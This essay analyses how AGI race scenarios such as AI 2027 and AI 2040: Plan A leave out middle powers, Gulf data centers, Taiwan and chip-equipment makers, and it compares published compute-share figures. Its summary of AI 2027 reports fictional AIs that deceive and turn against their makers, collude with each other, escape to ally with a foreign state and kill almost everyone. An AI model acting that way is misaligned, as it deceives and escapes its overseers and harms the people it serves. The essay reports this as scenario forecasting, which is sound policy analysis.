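# What AGI race scenarios leave out: middle powers, Gulf data centers and control of chipmaking equipment

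## AGI race scenarios and the countries outside them

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that can do roughly any cognitive task a skilled person can. Nobody knows when it will arrive, but since 2025 forecasters have written detailed scenarios in which it arrives within a few years. In most of them, the United States and China make the important decisions, while other countries protest, supply parts or play no role. Many of these other countries are what diplomats call middle powers, a loose term for countries that have real international influence but are not superpowers. A few of them make things that every AGI project needs.

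The best-known AGI race scenario is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit, published online in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who runs the nonprofit, described it on the Lawfare podcast as a "scenario forecast", one of many possible futures and the one that seemed most likely to its authors.

A scenario forecast includes dates and numbers. An ordinary essay might argue that China will fall behind for lack of chips, while *AI 2027* gives China about 12% of the world's AI computing capacity in mid-2026 and puts its best company six months behind the American leader. The AI Futures Project wrote it this way because it finds most claims about the future too vague to test and wants people to be able to look back years later and see who was right. The group's later essay, *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, recommends writing scenarios to find out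 where a policy proposal fails, because the writer has to keep deciding what happens next.

Governments tend to write scenarios differently. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the British Government Office for Science, gives officials five futures based on combinations of six uncertainties. It assigns no odds and warns that the futures are "not predictions". For countries that do not build the most advanced AI, it concludes that outcomes will depend on access to technology, on partnerships and on the ability to operate in a fragmented world. That is surely right, but it is hard to think of an event that would show it to be wrong, whereas *AI 2027* makes claims specific enough to dispute.

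The dates call for some caution. *AI 2027* treats 2027 as the single most likely year, but its writers' median estimates were later. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote their text, called the story something like an 80th-percentile fast case in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Which countries matter mostly does not depend on the exact year, though a slower arrival would give outsiders longer to build something of their own.

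### Why the cast is so small

A story must have few enough characters for a reader to follow. *AI 2027* has one fictional American company, OpenBrain, partly to avoid singling out a real one, and one Chinese company, DeepCent. The other American developers trail three to nine months behind and mostly drop out of the story. The AI Futures Project's role-playing exercise has the same limits. According to the project's *About Us* page, the exercise takes four hours and 8 to 14 players, and it begins just after an American company has built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it.

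There is nothing wrong in itself with giving other countries little space in a scenario, since every extra actor multiplies the possible paths and the author can write only one. But the group concedes in its essay on scenario scrutiny that readers cannot tell from a scenario which details its conclusions depend on. OpenBrain is explicitly a placeholder, but readers get no such guidance about a country that appears for one sentence and then disappears.

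### How a story about companies becomes one about states

Companies build the most capable AI systems, but governments become the main actors in AGI race scenarios for two reasons. The first is physical. Training a frontier model, one at or near the best capability that exists at the time, takes enormous amounts of compute, the processing capacity used to train and run AI. *AI 2027* puts the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Its fictional company builds data centers that could train a model with 10<sup>28</sup>, or 500 times as many. Training at that scale takes vast numbers of specialized chips and several gigawatts of electricity, and the chips and power supply must be located in some country and are subject to its laws. *Middle power AI agency* (2026), from the think tank Brookings, forecasts that five American companies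 will spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure.

Governments can also decide who gets the chips and the models, usually through export controls, which require a government licence to send goods, software or technology abroad. According to Brookings, the US government ordered the developer Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls.

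The second reason is speed. If AI systems become good at AI research, the developer with the best system may improve faster than its rivals. *AI 2027* measures the speedup with a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that a week of research with AI's help gets as far as a week and a half without it. In the scenario, the multiplier reaches 3 by early 2027. Suppose one developer starts six months ahead and works at a multiplier of 3, while its rival works at 1.5. Each month the leader makes three months' worth of progress and the rival makes one and a half, so after half a year the gap has grown from six months of ordinary research to fifteen.

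The multiplier in that calculation covers only better algorithms, which *AI 2027* credits with about half of current AI progress; the other half comes from more compute. The calculation also ignores diminishing returns to research and the possibility that a rival steals the leader's model, which would close much of the gap at once. Still, the mechanism explains why forecasters worry about an intelligence explosion, the rapid progress that follows when AI systems do most of the research that improves AI. In these scenarios, the explosion leads to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. *AI 2027* puts nine months between the first superhuman coder and superintelligence.

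A government that believes this has reason to fear coming second. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes states that would treat the contest as winner-take-all because they expect the loser to end up wholly subordinate. Other states, in its account, will see an ordinary technological race in which staying competitive is worthwhile. The two-player scenario, in which only the United States and China make choices that change the outcome, rests mostly on the first view. If leads do not compound, third countries have more time to catch up, buy their way in or obstruct the leaders.

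### The supply chain in outline

The AI supply chain starts with the companies that make the machines used in chip factories. The most advanced chip-printing machines come from ASML in the Netherlands, and American and Japanese firms make many of the others. TSMC runs the leading chip factories, in Taiwan, and South Korea leads in high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI processors need beside them to run at full speed. Chip design is mainly American, with Nvidia far ahead, and Huawei is the main Chinese designer. The finished chips go into data centers, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* put the US share of the world's capacity in clusters of AI chips at about 75% as of May 2025, and China's at 15%. The United States also leads in model development. Brookings cites South Korean government figures of 59 notable models from the United States in 2025, 35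 from China and eight from South Korea. The users at the end of the chain live all over the world. ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users by late 2025, according to the Government Office for Science. That is more than twice the population of the United States, and ChatGPT does not operate in China, so most of those users must live in neither country.

The two-player picture therefore fits the middle of the chain well but both ends rather badly. Alexander defends the picture in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), which discusses the AI Futures Project's next big scenario. He writes that only a few factories in the world can make AI chips, and that all of them are in the United States, China or "client states kept on very short leashes". On this view, Washington has the final say over Taiwan's factories. Brookings sees the dependence as mutual, since American technology companies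 need equipment, materials and memory from Europe, Japan and South Korea, which in turn need American processors and models. Each description could be true of different countries, or of the same country in different years.

### Two meanings of "middle power"

The term "middle power" is older than AI and has never had an agreed definition. It became popular again in January 2026, when Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that the American-backed rules-based order had collapsed and called on middle powers to unite. Until then, according to Oxford Political Review's *Beyond the Carney Moment* (2026), the term had been more a description than a doctrine.

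A middle power, in the general sense, is a state that ranks below the great powers and above the small ones. Scholars judge a state's rank by its wealth, military strength, regional influence and conduct in international institutions, and partly by whether its government calls it a middle power. Canada and Australia are the standard examples, and South Korea, Brazil and Indonesia usually count too. Britain and France often do not, because their nuclear weapons and permanent seats on the UN Security Council put them among the great powers.

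Writers on AI use a narrower test. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but whose market, regional influence or rules give it some leverage over how companies deploy their models. This definition includes Britain and France, along with Germany, Japan, India and South Korea. It also includes Kenya, Nigeria and Peru, which few diplomats would call middle powers.

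Schwab and colleagues count a country as hosting a frontier developer if a company headquartered there has trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a threshold taken from Californian law. France and Canada come closest, with Mistral AI and Cohere, but both companies' estimated compute falls below the threshold. I doubt a fixed threshold will stay useful, because the frontier keeps moving and a company could cross 10<sup>26</sup> without getting any closer to the leaders.

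Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) defines middle powers as countries that cannot compete with the United States and China in AI but still aim to influence how others develop, use and govern it. The paper lists sixteen of them plus the European Union. On the index of AI capacity it uses, the countries range from Singapore, third in the world, to Vietnam, 58th.

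The Gulf states show that these tests overlook hosted compute, meaning AI chips located in one country but owned or used by companies of another. Saudi Arabia belongs to the G20 and easily passes the general test, while the United Arab Emirates passes more because of its money and diplomacy than its size. Chatham House lists both, but Schwab and colleagues include only the Emirates. Neither state has a frontier developer of its own, but Abu Dhabi is to host a one-gigawatt cluster of data centers for OpenAI. Because the test of Schwab and colleagues is based on where developers have their headquarters, OpenAI could train its best model in Abu Dhabi and the Emirates would still count as having no frontier developer, even though the Emirati police would have physical access to the machines.

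Taiwan is hard to classify for the opposite reason. Few governments recognize it and it has no seat at the United Nations, so it hardly fits a definition based on diplomatic weight. Chatham House leaves it out, but Schwab and colleagues include it as a jurisdiction with its own AI rules and note that its chip industry has the highest market value of any they study. Neither list has a separate entry for the Netherlands, which appears only as part of the European Union. This is probably because both groups of researchers set out to study national AI policies and chose countries with policies worth comparing. A list of countries that could delay a data center in Texas would be different.

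For race scenarios, it makes sense to combine the two meanings and define a middle power as an economically advanced or influential country, other than the United States and China, that hosts no leading AI developer. Saudi Arabia, the Emirates, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and India all qualify. The definition leaves open whether any of them has power over the outcome.

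### The question

An author may leave a country out of a scenario because nothing that country could do would change the ending, or because the author never checked whether it could. Readers can't tell which from the scenario itself.

In its essay on scenario scrutiny, the AI Futures Project asks scenario writers to check whether their world is "in equilibrium", meaning that every actor has already taken the actions that best serve its interests, given what the others are doing. The same check applies to countries a scenario leaves out. Suppose a Gulf state hosts a tenth of an American company's chips, the value of those chips rises tenfold in a year, and the state's government asks for nothing. That scenario is plausible only if something stops the government from asking, and the writer should be able to say what.

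The group notes that actors may fail to pursue their interests because of ignorance or poor coordination, and asks only that a scenario's author state the reason. A scenario in which Europe has considerable leverage but cannot agree how to use it might well be realistic.

How much these countries matter also depends on which outcome one has in mind. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* accepts that policy has outsized leverage in the places where companies develop AI, but argues that the many other countries matter greatly for what advanced AI does to people's lives. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Race Worth Winning* (2026) argues that middle powers do not control whether or how anyone builds AI, and can now compete only over how well they adapt to it. If that is correct, scenarios can safely leave middle powers out if they end on the day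 superintelligence arrives, but not if they continue for another ten years.

Even people who support the same plan disagree about whether an agreement needs countries other than the United States and China. In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project scenario Alexander was writing about, the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Alexander thinks including the rest of the world would be a nice gesture but isn't strictly necessary, because no other country can do much with AI. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing the plan, say the agreement would ultimately include every country that controls a major AI program or part of the chip supply chain.

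So the question has to be answered country by country. Leaving a country out of the two-player scenario is a fair simplification unless that country could change who builds AGI, when, under what restraints or on what terms others get to use it, and would have reason to do so.

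## How the scenarios treat other countries

Governments outside the United States and China appear about ten times in *AI 2027*, and they change almost nothing. In other scenarios and plans for AGI, they do more, such as supplying chips, hosting data centers or joining a treaty, but the US and Chinese governments still make nearly all the important decisions.

### Third countries in *AI 2027*

AI 2027 has a single storyline until October 2027, then splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending. In the shared storyline, Russia is the first country other than the US and China to act. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal Agent-2, OpenBrain's best model, and Russian spies attempt the same theft but fail. The AI Futures Project explains that the Russians waited too long and infiltrated the wrong places. Russia regularly obtains algorithmic secrets from American companies but has no serious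 AGI project that could use them.

Britain starts from a better position, because OpenBrain has agreed to share its models with the British government's AI testing institute before deploying them. But the agreement defines deployment as release outside the company. By May 2027 OpenBrain is using Agent-3, which codes better and faster than any human, only for its own research, so it doesn't have to share the model and the British government remains "in the dark". According to a footnote, the European Union is behind for much the same reason.

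This is one of the few places where a scenario explains why a country is weak, and the explanation is sound. Rules that apply when a company releases a model don't cover models it keeps for internal use. In an intelligence explosion, those internal models matter most because the company wants them for its own AI research.

In August the White House gives its Five Eyes intelligence allies (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) useful information and limited access to isolated copies of Agent-3, to build goodwill in case of a conflict with China. In October a whistleblower reveals that OpenBrain's newest model may be working against the company, and the allies realize that Washington has been placating them with glimpses of obsolete models. European leaders accuse the United States of "creating rogue AGI" and hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join in.

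The coalition does not appear again in the story. The AI Futures Project lists three worries that lead the US government to tighten its control over OpenBrain: the AI's loyalties, the concentration of power in one company, and ordinary concerns such as job losses. It does not list foreign pressure. A committee of officials and company leaders then votes on what to do about the suspect model. The vote is 6–4 to keep using it in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down in the slowdown ending.

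Two votes separate human extinction from survival, so even modest foreign pressure might have mattered. No European country in the story makes a threat, though perhaps no such threat would have moved an American committee in the middle of an arms race. Russian propaganda is the foreign interference that comes closest to affecting the vote. Russian and Chinese bots help to inflame American public opinion, and in the slowdown ending the committee slows down because of public pressure and its members' own fear of the model.

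*AI 2027* gives a smaller state its most powerful role in a footnote. In August 2027, American intelligence agencies worry that a rogue AI might escape and ally with a foreign adversary for protection, though nothing comes of this in the story. The footnote compares such an AI to Hernán Cortés, who fled the Aztec capital, allied with Tlaxcala and other rival city-states, and destroyed the capital with largely native armies.

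Taiwan matters far more to the plot of AI 2027 than any other country outside the United States and China, but its government never makes a decision. TSMC still supplies more than 80% of American AI chips in August 2027. Chinese officials discuss a blockade or an invasion in mid-2026, and the American and Chinese militaries move forces around the island in February 2027. In the slowdown ending, China is preparing to invade by December 2027, but it does not invade in either ending. The scenario does not mention the Netherlands, Japan or South Korea, and it includes the Gulf states only as part of "the Middle East".

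### What happens to them in the endings

In the race ending, the United States and China spend 2028 and 2029 building robot armies while the rest of the world "watches the buildup in horror". The American and Chinese AIs, both disloyal to their makers, then arrange a peace that serves themselves. Other governments make one choice after that, which is to allow new special economic zones around the world, where the AIs can run factories free of the usual regulations. The AIs have already filled the American and Chinese zones, and they get permission for new ones easily because early investors have become trillionaires. In 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone.

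The small part that other countries play here seems reasonable, because the AIs already control both superpowers by the time anyone asks those countries for land. Refusing would probably delay the AIs by only a few months.

The slowdown ending has more politics, nearly all of it in one paragraph set in February 2028. Russia hints at "strategic countermeasures" but never takes them. Some European leaders call for an independent AI effort, but Europe lacks the capability. The Middle East, Africa and South America uneasily recognize their growing irrelevance.

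That July the American and Chinese AIs negotiate a treaty. To enforce it, both countries agree to replace their chips with new ones that can run only treaty-compliant AIs, and in August the chip factories begin switching over. If TSMC's share is still near 80%, many of those factories must be in Taiwan, but nobody asks the Taiwanese government for permission. By 2030 an AI-assisted coup has brought down the Chinese government, and similar things have happened elsewhere. Countries are joining a world government that is called the United Nations and is under "obvious US control".

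In this ending, foreign aid and a basic income end poverty even in poor countries, but people there depend on American goodwill. Earlier, the committee that controls the AI considers whether it should serve the interests of all humans or only Americans, and its members mostly avoid answering.

### How much compute is left over

The figures in *AI 2027* imply that countries other than the United States and China have very little AI hardware. For 2026, the AI Futures Project gives 38 gigawatts (GW) of peak power for AI worldwide, of which 33 GW is in the United States. China has 12% of the world's compute, which would take about 4.6 GW if power use is proportional to compute. All other countries would share the remaining 0.4 GW.

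Another figure in the scenario supports this. In February 2027, a single zone drawing 2 GW holds 40% of China's AI compute. At that rate, all of China's AI compute would draw 5 GW, leaving none for the other countries.

For August 2027, the scenario gives American companies 70% of the world's AI compute and China 10%. The remaining 20% equals OpenBrain's share and is twice China's, but the scenario never identifies who owns it.

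| | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI power in 2026, by location | 33 GW (87%) | about 4.6 GW (12%) | about 0.4 GW (1%) |
| AI compute in August 2027, by owner | 70% | 10% | 20% |

The two rows count different things. The 33 GW must refer to machines on American soil, because the scenario presents it as 2.5% of American generating capacity. The 70% is the combined share of American companies, wherever their machines are. A chip that an American company owns and runs in Abu Dhabi would count as foreign in the first row and American in the second.

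The count by location leaves almost no room for hosted compute, and the count by owner includes it in the American share. Neither figure shows how many chips OpenBrain would lose if a foreign government cut the power. In the story it would apparently lose none, because its data centers are all in the United States.

The two counts are also hard to reconcile. If 87% of AI power is in the United States and American companies own only 70% of compute, foreigners must own at least 17% of the world's AI compute inside the United States. Any data centers that American companies have abroad would raise that share. The shares could have shifted in the months between the two figures, but America pulls ahead in the plot during that time. The figures probably come from separate estimates that nobody checked against each other. A footnote in the slowdown ending adds to the confusion by attributing the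 70% to "the US as a whole".

The discrepancy hardly matters in a scenario about the United States and China, because the United States is far ahead by either count. It matters much more for all other countries, whose figure is 1% by one count and 20% by the other.

Even 20% might provide little usable compute. The same footnote gives an estimate that more than a quarter of American compute is too scattered, too busy with critical work or too hard to secure for OpenBrain to use. Compute spread over dozens of countries would surely be even harder to combine, though a few large sites would be easier. If China could use even half of the unassigned compute, it would have as much as OpenBrain had before the US government gave OpenBrain its competitors' data centers.

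The location figures have proved less accurate. The Council on Foreign Relations' shares for May 2025 leave about 10% for other countries, although its measure is slightly different. The one-gigawatt cluster planned for OpenAI in Abu Dhabi alone would use more than twice the 0.4 GW that *AI 2027* leaves for the rest of the world.

Some of this is excusable because *AI 2027* came out on April 3, 2025, about six weeks before the United States announced its big AI agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. *AI 2027* could not have accounted for the terms, though the idea of building American AI in the Gulf was already being discussed.

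### Hosts, allies and saboteurs

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had warned against that idea ten months earlier. In his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), he expects AGI by about 2027, followed by an American government project to build superintelligence. He argues that the project's computing clusters must not be in Middle Eastern dictatorships. A host government could steal the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and perhaps pass them to China. It could also seize the data center, or threaten to, once the race became tense. He compares the danger to America's dependence on Middle Eastern oil in the 1970s.

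In Aschenbrenner's account, Gulf rulers could take AGI away from the country that built it, which gives them more power than any third country has in *AI 2027*. He wants to prevent this by keeping the clusters in the United States or close democratic allies. His argument supports the two-player scenario only if American companies turn down third countries' money and electricity, which would otherwise give those countries a hold over the American project.

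Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* proposes a coalition of allies modeled on the Quebec Agreement of 1943, under which the United States and Britain pooled their work on the atomic bomb. Britain would bring Google DeepMind, Japan and South Korea their part of the chip supply chain, and NATO members a broad industrial base. A wider group of countries would get the peaceful benefits of superintelligence in return for not building their own. The essays give much less guidance on what the United States should do if Japan or South Korea asks for more than it wants to give. The title of the podcast interview about them, *China/US Super Intelligence Race, 2027 AGI, & The Return of History*, suggests that their main focus is the race between the United States and China.

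*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that if one state bids for AI dominance, its rivals will sabotage the project through cyberattacks or, if those fail, physical attacks on its data centers. Each side knows this, so each has reason to hold back. The paper calls this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

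The paper is mainly about superpowers, but its mechanism isn't limited to two countries. Disabling a data center takes only hackers or missiles, and several countries with no hope of building AGI have both. The AI Futures Project cites the paper in *AI 2027* when China considers going to war to force a slowdown. Two months later in the story, Russia hints at countermeasures. Russia has the missiles and good reason to fear American superintelligence, so its hint should worry Washington about as much as China's threats do. The two-player picture looks weakest on its own terms here, because *AI 2027* applies the logic of sabotage to China and then drops it for Russia without giving a reason.

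Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang give less attention to friendly countries. They worry that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would cut off America's supply of AI chips, and they recommend building chip factories in the United States. Those factories would protect the American supply, but they would also weaken one of Taiwan's best arguments for American protection.

### Agreements that begin with two countries

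A treaty to restrain AI has to account for third countries, because those that stay outside could ruin it. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, published a draft agreement. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China, and open to other countries, would limit the size of training runs, ban research that leads toward superintelligence and track AI chips.

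Countries that did not join the treaty could become havens for AI researchers. Few people can advance frontier AI, and if their work became illegal at home, some of them might move. A non-member with enough chips might also gamble that it could reach superintelligence before anyone stopped it. The members would then have to sabotage its project or give up on the treaty and race as well. This possibility gives non-members power, but few of them could use it. Researchers without a large stock of chips are not much of a threat, and the draft treaty's chip tracking aims to keep such stocks out of non-members' hands.

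*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, describes a US–China deal that delays superintelligence by ten years, from 2030. The project calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction, and puts the chance of something like it happening at 5 to 20%, according to Rodriguez and Cox. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of it, explains in Astral Codex Ten that the American government makes only good choices in the scenario, while everyone else behaves realistically and tries to thwart America when that benefits them.

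Under the deal, the two governments first take control of the supply of new chips, find out where the existing ones are, and move nearly all of them into data centers that both sides can inspect. To control the supply, Alexander writes, they "simply tell" the chip companies and factories to sell only to licensed customers, and both governments send inspectors to check that they comply.

Those factories include TSMC's, so the plan as Alexander describes it seems to put Chinese government inspectors in Taiwan, which China claims as its own territory. In a realistic scenario, Taiwan's government and voters would have strong feelings about this. Washington might be able to overrule them, but it could hardly do so just by telling them to accept the inspectors.

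Other countries enter the deal later, and accounts of their role differ. Alexander calls them "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" who agree to follow the rules in return for data centers on their territory, access to the AIs and a share of the wealth that AI produces. In Rodriguez and Cox's summary they sound more like full members, since each country regulates its own companies and can check what the others are doing. Alexander stresses that his post is his own opinion, so the second account may be closer to the plan.

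The plan's text falls somewhere between the two. The AI Futures Project writes that the deal leads to a worldwide ban on training practices that "a majority of nations (weighted by bargaining clout)" consider unsafe. It gives an example from 2031, when a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after its release. People around the world debate the discovery publicly. Chinese regulators think it is fine and American ones want to ban it, so the president calls Xi Jinping. They bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too, and no third government takes part in the decision.

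A critic's essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that this is not a decision procedure. The critic points out that treaties are usually meant to settle disputes by something other than raw power, and doubts that either superpower would let other countries cast the deciding vote, especially China, which would expect the democracies to outvote it. A member of the team behind the plan replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and decided to let countries muddle through case by case, which would still be better than the present situation.

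The reply is reasonable for the superpowers, since they would probably ignore any voting rule they disliked, but it leaves other countries' position undefined. "Bargaining clout" could mean compute, chip factories, markets or missiles, and the Netherlands would have a lot by one measure and almost none by another.

Daniel Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that the deal would resemble the constant coordination between the United States and the Soviet Union during the Second World War, when the staffs of two hostile governments planned a war together. Britain also took part in the wartime conferences, where the three governments redrew Poland's borders without Poland present.

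Still, most countries would probably end up with more under Plan A than in either ending of *AI 2027*. One of its principles is to let other companies and countries catch up, which the pause in capabilities and the publication of AI research make possible. By the mid-2030s, companies in several countries have reached the maximum permitted capability. AIs from other countries help watch for misbehavior inside the data centers. Alexander expects every country with advanced AIs to eventually decide which values to give them, or leave the choice to companies and individuals. By then, some of today's middle powers would host leading developers, and their influence would presumably grow.

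The opening years are the difficult part, because the plan tolerates very little hidden compute. It estimates that 98.5% of existing chips will be located and that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to achieve an intelligence explosion. In *AI 2027*, 20% of compute belongs to neither American companies nor China, about thirteen times that margin. The two scenarios have different timelines, so the numbers may not carry over. But if third countries hold anything like that share, the deal depends on their participation from the start, and Alexander is wrong to call it a nice gesture. The two superpowers might coerce them into joining by cutting off their supply of new chips.

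Under Plan A, Mongolia and Canada could host data centers for the United States and China. The plan needs a way to undo progress if the deal between the two superpowers collapses, because each would otherwise return to the race with far more chips. One option in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* is a kill switch that the rival controls. Another is to build new American data centers in Mongolia, which borders China, and new Chinese ones in Canada, which borders the United States. Each superpower could then destroy its rival's chips near its own border, without attacking the rival's territory and starting a world war. The podcast Buying Into the Singularity, which interviewed two of the plan's authors, calls this principle "mutually assured compute destruction".

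The arrangement is clever for the superpowers, but it requires Mongolia to let China bomb part of its territory under certain conditions. The Mongolian government would control the land, the roads and perhaps the electricity supply of data centers that the American economy depended on, so it could threaten to expel the operators or refuse entry to inspectors. If everyone except the Americans behaves realistically, Mongolia would ask for a lot of money, and probably for a say in when China may attack.

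## What makes a country a player

A country is a player in an AGI race if different choices by its government would change the outcome. A country can be important without being a player. Taiwan is important in *AI 2027* because an earthquake there would disrupt everyone's plans, but it is not a player because its government makes no decisions in the scenario.

The choices have to be ones a government might really make, so the Dutch government's ability, in theory, to blow up ASML's factory doesn't count as influence. It also matters whether another country can step in. If a country refuses to host an American company's data center, the company can build it elsewhere, and the refusal changes very little. In *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, a World Bank working paper, Lokshin (2026) modeled the cost of producing AI compute in 85 countries and found differences of only 12–20%, because chips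 make up most of the cost and are priced about the same everywhere. Once the chips are running, though, a replacement site would take a couple of years to build, so a country with no influence when it signs the contract may have a good deal three years later.

Some countries have influence only as a group. If five governments each hosted 4% of the world's AI chips, none could do much alone by cutting power to its chips, but together they could idle a fifth of the total.

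### Four outcomes a country might change

A country might affect how soon AGI arrives, who leads the race, how it ends, or who benefits and who suffers. It can have a large effect on one of these and almost none on the others.

When AGI arrives depends partly on chip supply. According to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, chip production now limits the growth of AI compute, and new factories take years to build. TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip (Stanford HAI, *AI Index Report 2026*). A government that held up chip production could therefore delay AGI everywhere, even if it had no AI developers of its own.

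Third countries can also affect who leads, even if they have no prospect of leading themselves. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of data and analysis from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. By 2028 the figure could be around 1% if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips. Countries that export these chips therefore have some influence over how far China trails.

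The race could end in a war, a treaty or a loss of control over the AI itself, and a country can affect which of these happens without having an AI industry. For example, Russia could start a war over AI, and a country could make a treaty fail by staying out of it.

Anton Leicht, who writes a newsletter on AI policy, is mainly concerned with who benefits and who suffers. His *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World* is the essay on neutrality that AI Frontiers published under another title. A second essay, *The Awareness Gap*, has more on how states without frontier developers shape what AI does to people. Leicht writes there that an advanced economy had about enough electricity and chips in 2024 to keep up with the use of AI, but may not by 2028 unless its government has cleared the way for power plants and data centers. The US government can also tax AI developers to support people who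 lose their jobs, which other governments can't do as easily.

By this measure, nearly every government is a player, at least for its own citizens. This claim is true but fairly weak, since one could say the same of electricity or vaccines. It also assumes that the race ends with people alive and governments in charge.

### The argument for two players

Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, an opinion essay in Time, treats it as a fact to lament that the rest of the world has little say over AI. The best argument that this really is a fact has four premises:

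1. Frontier AI needs concentrated compute, capital and talent.
2. Only the United States and China have them.
3. Once AI improves AI, the lead grows faster than others can respond.
4. Other states follow one of the two.

Without the claim about followers, the argument shows only that no third country will win the race. A country that cannot win may still be able to delay the race, spoil it or sell its help to the higher bidder.

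### Why frontier AI is concentrated

Training a model costs the same whether a thousand people will use it or a billion, and the developer has to pay before anyone does. Running the model costs more with every user, but data centers in many countries can share that work. This difference is why countries that want a frontier model would have to pool their resources, according to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo from Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative and other institutions. The memo projects that the most expensive training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and the most expensive computing cluster $20.6 billion, up from $3 billion. These projections extrapolate from past growth, and some forecasts the memo cites are far higher.

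Annual spending on data centers is much larger than the price of any one cluster. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy 2026), puts this year's worldwide total at almost $1 trillion, most of it spent by America's biggest technology companies. Reaching the frontier also seems to require a concentration of researchers. Meta had plenty of chips and data but struggled to get there, partly because it was short of leading researchers, according to Abecassis and colleagues.

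A large rich country could afford a $20 billion cluster, and the European Union alone has committed about that much to AI computing. Staying at the frontier costs much more, because it takes repeated training runs, failed experiments, and a bigger cluster every year or two. Abecassis and colleagues doubt that any single country outside the United States and China could sustain this without something like a wartime economy.

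But governments do run wartime economies when they are frightened enough, and two-player scenarios assume that the US and Chinese governments are very frightened. If AGI looks decisive to them, it should eventually look decisive to the Japanese and French governments too. So the premise holds for countries that treat AI as one priority among many, but it is less secure for a country that becomes convinced early enough that AGI will be decisive.

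### How much compute the rest of the world has

Nearly all the published figures for the rest of the world go back to Epoch AI. The table gives three counts, all by location.

| What the count covers | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known clusters, May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | about 10% |
| Known clusters, October 2025 | 78% | 17% | under 6% (other G7 members only) |
| Chips acquired since 2022, as of October 2026 | 72% | about 10% | about 18% |

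The October 2025 row comes from Abecassis and colleagues, who measure compute in H100 equivalents (multiples of one Nvidia H100 chip). They count 1,079,000 for the United States, 231,000 for China and 79,000 for the other G7 members combined. Their chart omits the Gulf states, South Korea and India, which are among the countries most likely to matter. The three figures total about 1.4 million, less than a tenth of the 16 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI estimates were running worldwide at the end of 2025.

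The May 2025 shares come from the same Epoch AI list of clusters. Phillips-Robins and colleagues use this list when they write that "almost three-quarters" of the world's advanced AI clusters were on American soil, with less than 5% in the European Union. The Oxford and Carnegie figures agree because they share a source, so neither confirms the other.

A list of known clusters overstates the share of countries whose companies announce what they build, so the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese entries as a lower bound. Large sites are also easier to find than small ones, and Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that the 60 or so biggest AI data centers accounted for only about 27% of the world's AI compute in July 2026.

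The newest count, which Epoch AI published on October 27, 2026, uses customs records, so it can include chips that nobody has announced. It puts the share of AI compute outside the United States and China at about 18%, nearly twice the older figure. Better counting probably explains most of the difference. According to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, the United States obtained 78% of new AI compute in the first half of 2026. That is more than its 72% share since 2022, so the combined share of everyone else, including China, has been shrinking.

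Customs records miss smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. If the count includes some smuggled chips under the countries they passed through, part of the 18% should be counted as China's.

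None of these counts shows who controls the chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that companies rent much of this compute remotely, so a cluster in one country may be working for a developer in another. Epoch AI also counts by owner and finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The other 29% includes the remaining American companies, all the Chinese ones and everybody else. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* uses Epoch AI's database of notable models to show that developers in the United States and China now account for nearly all the compute used to train frontier models.

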